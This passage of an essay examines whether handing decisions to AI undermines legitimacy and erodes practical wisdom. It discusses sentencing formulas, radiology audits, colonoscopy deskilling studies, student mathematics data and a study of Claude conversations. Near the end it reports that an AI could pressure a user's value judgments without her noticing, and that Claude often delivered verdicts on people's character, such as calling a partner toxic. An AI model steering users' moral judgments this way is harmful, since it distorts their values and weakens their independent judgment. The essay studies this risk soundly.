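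That argument concerns what people recognise as legitimate, and people can be wrong. They might accept an unfair judge with a reassuring manner and reject a fair machine. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that, whatever people perceive, a justification can show that a sentence was permissible without showing that the right body imposed it by a proper procedure. If a software company secretly chose Leo's sentence, he could still ask what gave the company the power to choose, even if the sentence was fair.

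Raz's theory has difficulty here because he judges authorities mainly by how well they help people act on their reasons. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that a tendency to produce sound outcomes can't fully explain democratic authority. Two equally good sentencing codes could differ in legitimacy if citizens had a say in only one of them.

But none of this requires a human to decide each case. A legislature could debate a sentencing formula, publish it and let defendants appeal, and Leo might find a one-page table of points easier to follow than a judge's remarks. Judges' reasons can also be obscure, and may not be what led to the verdict. The objection is therefore strongest against systems that are secret or too complex to explain, and against officials who adopt them without public approval. A government might have to give up some predictive accuracy to use a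 formula that citizens can understand. For sentencing, that seems justified, because prediction serves only one of the purposes of a sentence.

The public can more easily tolerate an opaque system for reading scans, since trials can show that it works and Ruth can ask for a second opinion. Amina's choice is private and needs no public justification, but a state agency would need one if it used the system to decide who could train as a teacher.

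### Deciding to defer and drifting into it

Two radiologists accept every answer the scan system gives for a month. One had first studied its results on 5,000 patients like hers, decided which kinds of scan to leave to it and arranged to hear about its mistakes. The other had begun by checking every scan, found that the system was usually right and gradually stopped checking. Neither deliberates about Ruth, but the first radiologist deliberated about whether to rely on the system, while the second slipped into cognitive surrender without ever deciding to rely on it.

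Raz's comparison with technical devices fits only the first radiologist. He says that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable, because otherwise a person who follows it improves her decisions only by luck. Kirby argues that this conflicts with other parts of Raz's work, which seem to imply that people can be bound by an authority they don't believe in, because following an authority preserves self-reliance only if one believes that it is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises the condition itself. Whether or not the condition belongs in a theory of government, something like it is needed to distinguish the two radiologists, since the second might be following an excellent system but has only a general impression of it.

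The difference matters in practice when the system's accuracy changes. Suppose it falls from 95% to 85% after the hospital buys a new scanner. If the first radiologist's department checks 100 random scans a month against later findings, and investigates whenever it finds 10 or more mistakes, it has about a 94% chance of noticing the fall in the first full month. If accuracy had stayed at 95%, the department would investigate in only about 3% of months. If it checked only 20 scans a month, it would have about an 18% chance of seeing at most one mistake even after the fall, and might conclude that nothing was wrong. The second radiologist has no such check and would probably keep relying on the system.

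A considered decision to defer to a system therefore needs evidence from similar cases, limits on what the system decides and a way to tell when the evidence no longer holds. Whoever makes it must also have the authority to do so. A radiologist can decide how to read scans, within her hospital's rules, but Leo's judge can't adopt a sentencing machine just because she finds it reliable. That decision belongs to the legislature, but no later finding would show whether eight months was the right sentence. The legislature could monitor reoffending, consistency and successful appeals, and it would have to keep debating what those measures don't cover.

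Amina can't run an audit on her own life, but she can let a system answer factual questions, such as how salaries compare or how many new teachers leave within five years, and make the choice herself. The radiology department can defer to a system on much more, provided that someone there keeps enough skill to investigate when the audit finds 12 mistakes. That skill will be harder to keep if everyone has spent years accepting the system's answers.

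## Whether handing over decisions weakens judgment over time

Some philosophers worry that people could lose moral and practical judgment, just as radiologists could lose the ability to read scans. These philosophers draw on Aristotle's account of how people acquire such judgment.

### The practical-wisdom argument

Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. They acquire practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the trained ability to see what a particular situation requires, partly through such experience. Suppose a charity for orphans asks a woman for money. She has to consider whether the appeal is honest, what else she must pay for this month and how this cause compares with others. No rule determines how much she should give, and she gets better at judging such requests by responding to many of them.

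Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, thinks AI threatens this kind of practice. In an interview with CommonWealth Beacon, he compared judgment to a muscle that people must "use … or lose". People used to decide who should get a promotion or a mortgage by weighing the particulars, he said, and machines increasingly do it for them. The argument has four steps:

1. People develop and keep practical wisdom by judging particular cases.
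2. Much of this practice comes from everyday decisions, many of them at work.
3. AI systems are taking over many of these decisions.
4. So people will get less practice, and their practical wisdom will weaken.

A stronger version of the claim is that weakened judgment in one area will spread to others. A manager who no longer weighs whom to hire might also become worse at judging how to treat a friend.

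None of these steps depends on the systems making mistakes. If a system took over Marta's job applications and got every one right, she would still stop weighing them. Greater accuracy could speed up the loss of judgment, because people would have good reason to hand over more decisions. Eisikovits says that companies can fix biased systems under enough political and commercial pressure, but that a loss of human capacity is much harder to address.

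The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this kind of loss "moral deskilling" in 2015. Iannuccilli, in *A Philosophical Approach to Judicial AI*, quotes her view that moral skills are "intrinsically valuable". Vallor argues that people would be diminished if they were helpless to act justly without machines, even if those machines could guide all human dealings to the most just and compassionate outcomes possible.

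Her example involves complete helplessness, so it gives less guidance about a partial loss. Suppose Marta wrongly refuses 50 good applicants a month and the system would refuse only 20. If the retailer keeps her in charge to preserve her judgment, 30 more good applicants are wrongly refused each month. The retailer could avoid this by letting the system's decisions take effect while Marta judges a sample of files for training. She would then practise evaluating people, but not taking responsibility for what happens to them.

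### Which decisions train judgment

Aristotle himself qualifies the first step by noting that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones. Marta rarely learns how the people she refused would have done in the job. Ten years of refusals could therefore make her faster and more confident without making her wiser, and if she tends to mark down unfamiliar surnames, repetition may strengthen the habit. She might lose little practical wisdom if she no longer made such decisions.

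Some everyday decisions give no practice in judgment, such as Marta's 700 refusals of applicants without the required licence. A system that removed those files would leave her more time for the other 300.

If AI took the easy cases and left people the hard ones, experienced officers could get the best practice. But a beginner would have to start with the cases she is least able to judge. She learns what an ordinary application looks like by reading ordinary applications, and without that background she may not notice when something is odd.

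### Whether supervising counts as practice

A defender of AI can reply to the third step that these systems move judgment elsewhere rather than remove it. People still have to choose the criteria, investigate errors and hear appeals. This can take a lot of judgment, as when the fellowship panel argues about what the award is for.

However, it may occupy far fewer people. Suppose the retailer has 20 recruitment officers who each judge 300 difficult files a month. It replaces them with a system and keeps two officers to set the criteria and hear 100 appeals a month. Those two may become wiser than any of the original 20 were, but people now judge 100 cases a month instead of 6,000, and the other 18 officers have lost this practice entirely.

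If all 20 officers stay and approve the system's recommendations, those who form their own view before looking at the recommendation still practise most of what they did before. An officer who confirms each refusal in 20 seconds gets little practice in deciding cases.

The officers could also exercise judgment outside work, by raising children or serving on a school board. This can partly make up for the lost practice only if judgment transfers from one area of life to another. But if it does transfer, losing practice at work could also weaken their judgment at home. If it doesn't, the lost practice won't harm their friendships, but nothing they do outside work will keep them good at assessing job applicants.

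### Earlier rules and tools

Bureaucratic rules took decisions away from people long before AI did. Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, gave a man who had robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun less than the required minimum sentence, and let him work during the day to support his family. When a higher court ordered her to impose the minimum, she did so and then resigned.

Forer's case shows that a rule can stop a good judge from using her judgment, but not that the rule weakened her judgment, since she evidently still had a firm view of what the man deserved. A study of whether judgment weakens would look at judges who stayed for twenty years, or who had never worked without the rule.

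Earlier tools also took over skills without any obvious decline in people's general ability to reason. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* argues that calculators and search engines only let people offload some mental work, whereas generative AI can take over the reasoning as well. That seems right about arithmetic, though the study doesn't measure the effects of calculators. AI may differ from fixed rules in a similar way. A fixed rule usually doesn't fit every case, and an official has to judge the rest. A language model will answer those cases too, so it can take over the practice at judging that rules left to people.

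### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

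In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations, when doctors were getting used to the AI.

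The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. When working without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison clinics that never used AI, so other changes may have contributed to its results. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, who suggests that the heavier workload could have affected the results. The researchers also didn't know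 why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and the chance of having an adenoma varies with the patient's complaint.

The results with AI don't show whether using it weakened the doctors' skill. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, which was better than their 22.4% without it but no better than their earlier unaided rate. The AI may have made up for part of a weakness it had caused, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas and the AI helped as it normally does.

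Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill, since it would be surprising if they forgot in a few months what they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A lapse in attention can harm patients just as much as a lost skill, but it might disappear quickly once the AI is gone.

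Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. This is a different measure from the Polish one, so the rates in the table are comparable only within each row:

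| Examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any weakening among them may be temporary.

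That explanation is reasonable, but the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors even while it was on, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, and people are unlikely to become dependent on a tool they ignore. The estimate is also imprecise. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and called that finding an early signal.

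### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and their last phase came about 17 months after their first, so one might expect them to have improved with practice. The study can't show whether they would have improved more without AI, because it had no group of trainees who never used AI. Three of the seven also performed no more than 25 examinations in the final phase.

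Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

Research on students provides more evidence about failure to acquire a skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with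 no detectable change in Grade 5.

When students took a placement test without supervision, the time they spent on word problems also fell relative to graph problems, but it didn't when they were supervised. This suggests the unsupervised students were getting help rather than simply becoming faster.

The researchers then examined 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. If students had previously got 60% right, a 25% fall in the odds would take them to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

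The study never observed anyone using AI, and its data on study time and test answers came from different groups of students. The researchers say that no other explanation they can identify predicts the whole pattern. But two causes together might. Students could be using chatbots in unsupervised tests, which would raise those scores, while weaker reading skills lowered their scores on supervised word problems. (Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.)

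Randomised trials avoid this difficulty because researchers assign access to AI at random. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes one from 2025 by Bastani and colleagues, in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Students with access did 48% better than the others during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. The paper also cites three experiments from 2026 by Liu and colleagues, in which people did better at mathematics and reading with AI, but persisted less and performed worse when they then had to work without it.

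The students in the 2025 trial were learning the material, so the exam result suggests that they failed to gain a skill. An experienced doctor who becomes careless may recover after a few weeks without AI, whereas someone who never learned has nothing to recover. An organisation can therefore lose a skill even if AI does no harm to the people who already have it. If a tenth of an office's staff leave each year and newcomers replace them, the share who remain from before the system arrived after seven years is

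0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

so just over half the staff will never have done the job there without the system.

### How often people hand over moral questions

All of these studies concern technical or academic skills. Applying them to practical wisdom assumes that people lose or fail to acquire moral judgment in much the same way. One reason to doubt this is that people face moral questions throughout their lives, whereas most practise algebra only at school. They would have to hand over a large share of their moral decisions before they ran short of practice.

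*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how often people do this. It studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit those values. In one of their examples, someone correctly believes that a forest is ecologically important, but a conversation with an AI pressures her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first.

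A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude models screened the conversations and rated each type of potential as absent, mild, moderate or severe. The Decoder reports these rates for severe cases:

| Type of potential | What it involves | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could lead the user to false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
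| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over actions or decisions that involve values | 1 in 6,000 |

The middle row is the most relevant to practical wisdom. A severe rating meant the user systematically relied on the AI for moral judgment, for example by saying she trusted only its ethical guidance. A moderate rating meant the user regularly treated it as an arbiter of right and wrong. Sharma and colleagues examined 7,883 conversations with one of these two ratings, which would be about 1 in 190 if all of them came from the same sample. Users typically asked questions such as "am I wrong" and rarely disputed the answer. The AI most often responded by judging someone's character, for instance calling a partner toxic.

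These rates may understate how often people hand over moral questions, because many conversations raise none. Software development alone accounted for about 40% of conversations. If one conversation in ten involved a moral question, 1 in 2,100 overall would mean 1 in 210 of the relevant ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one of the three types. Some people are taking private decisions to a machine too, which may weaken the hope that they will practise judgment in private life when machines take over their decisions at work.

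A person can ask an assistant for a moral opinion and still form their own. A man who asks whether he was unfair to his sister may think hard about the answer afterward, as he might after talking to a friend. The researchers found no case in which a conversation had distorted someone's value judgment, but they could detect this only if the user expressed the distorted judgment in the same conversation. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion more favorably than average, so user satisfaction would be a poor way to detect a problem.

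The study can't show whether anyone's judgment became weaker. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person, not by her capacities, and they don't regard every lost skill as harmful. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. A lost skill matters if she needs it to see the world accurately, sense what she values or act accordingly. Moral judgment would qualify, but the researchers rated single conversations, so their data can't distinguish one person who asks Claude for a verdict every week for a year from 52 people who each ask once. The practical-wisdom argument applies far more strongly to the person who asks every week.

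### A direct test of moral judgment

A direct test would have to follow the same people for years. Researchers could randomly assign recruitment officers to three groups. The first would decide without an automated system, the second would record a verdict before seeing the system's recommendation, and the third would see the recommendation first. Each group would include newcomers and experienced officers, so researchers could distinguish failing to develop judgment from losing it.

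Twice a year, every officer would take a version of the clinic's hidden-reason test, judging 20 pairs of invented cases without help. The cases in each pair would differ in one detail that either should matter, such as a note explaining that the applicant left her last job to care for her dying father, or shouldn't, such as a surname. Some pairs would concern other matters, such as whether to break a promise to a friend, to test whether any weakness in judgment extends beyond hiring.

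People with different moral views would have to agree beforehand on which details should matter. This would exclude the most disputed questions, so the test would measure only part of practical wisdom. After three years, the third group would work without the system for two months and take a test on the first day and another on the last. If their scores recovered quickly, the problem was probably attention or effort.

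The study would have to be large. Suppose officers without a system respond correctly to 60% of the pairs, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 54% in another group at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 1,060 independent answers per group. But answers from the same officer tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the researchers must multiply that number by

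1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

which gives about 3,100 answers, or 155 officers per group. Three groups would require 465 officers, or 930 to get equally precise results for newcomers and experienced officers separately. The Polish colonoscopy study had 19 doctors, and the Norwegian one had 13.
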